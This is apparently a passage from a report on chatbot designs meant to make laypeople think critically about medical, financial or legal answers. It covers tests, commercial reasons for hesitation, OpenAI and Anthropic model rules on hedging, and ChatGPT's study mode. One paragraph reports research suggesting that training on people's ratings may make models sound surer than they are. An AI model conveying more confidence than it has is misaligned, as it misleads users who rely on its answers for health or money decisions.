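Few of these designs have been tested on novices in medicine, law, finance or biology. The table lists tests on members of the public with medical or financial questions, including a test of the chatbot that Ross and colleagues instructed to correct financial misconceptions.

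| Domain | Design | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Cautious probabilities for blood cells | Confidence and accuracy |
| Medicine | Cards about the risks of AI health advice | Trust in AI |
| Nutrition | Choosing first, clicking or waiting | Accuracy |
| Finance | Chatbot told to correct misconceptions | Beliefs |
| Finance and medicine | Disclaimers in different positions | Trust in the information |

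Only the blood-cell experiment compared people's confidence with their accuracy, and patients do not read cell images. No published experiment seems to have tested any of these designs on laypeople with legal problems or novices doing laboratory work.

Developers also have commercial reasons to hesitate. A chatbot that asks people to think first is slower and can make them feel less capable, and Eleftheriou and colleagues expect that many students who liked Deep3 would still go back to the tools they already use. People skip optional effort too, and participants using Deep3's counterargument version answered about 0.8 quizzes per task out of about 2.5 offered. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* suggests that if people prefer confident answers, this training may make models sound surer than they should.

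Forcing users to slow down can itself be dangerous. Someone with sudden chest pain should not have to type out their own diagnosis before a chatbot tells them to call an ambulance, but someone drafting a complaint can spare ten minutes.

The companies' published rules for their models show the same tension. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and no answer above a wrong answer, hedged or not. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, but should also avoid unnecessary warnings and disclaimers. Neither document shows how well the models follow these rules.

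ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is the closest equivalent to Deep3's hints in a major product. It asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer straight away. Users have to turn such modes on, and *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* proposes that chatbots detect when a task calls for critical thinking and suggest a mode like this. Without that suggestion, people who already feel they understand their illness or lawsuit have little reason to look for the setting.
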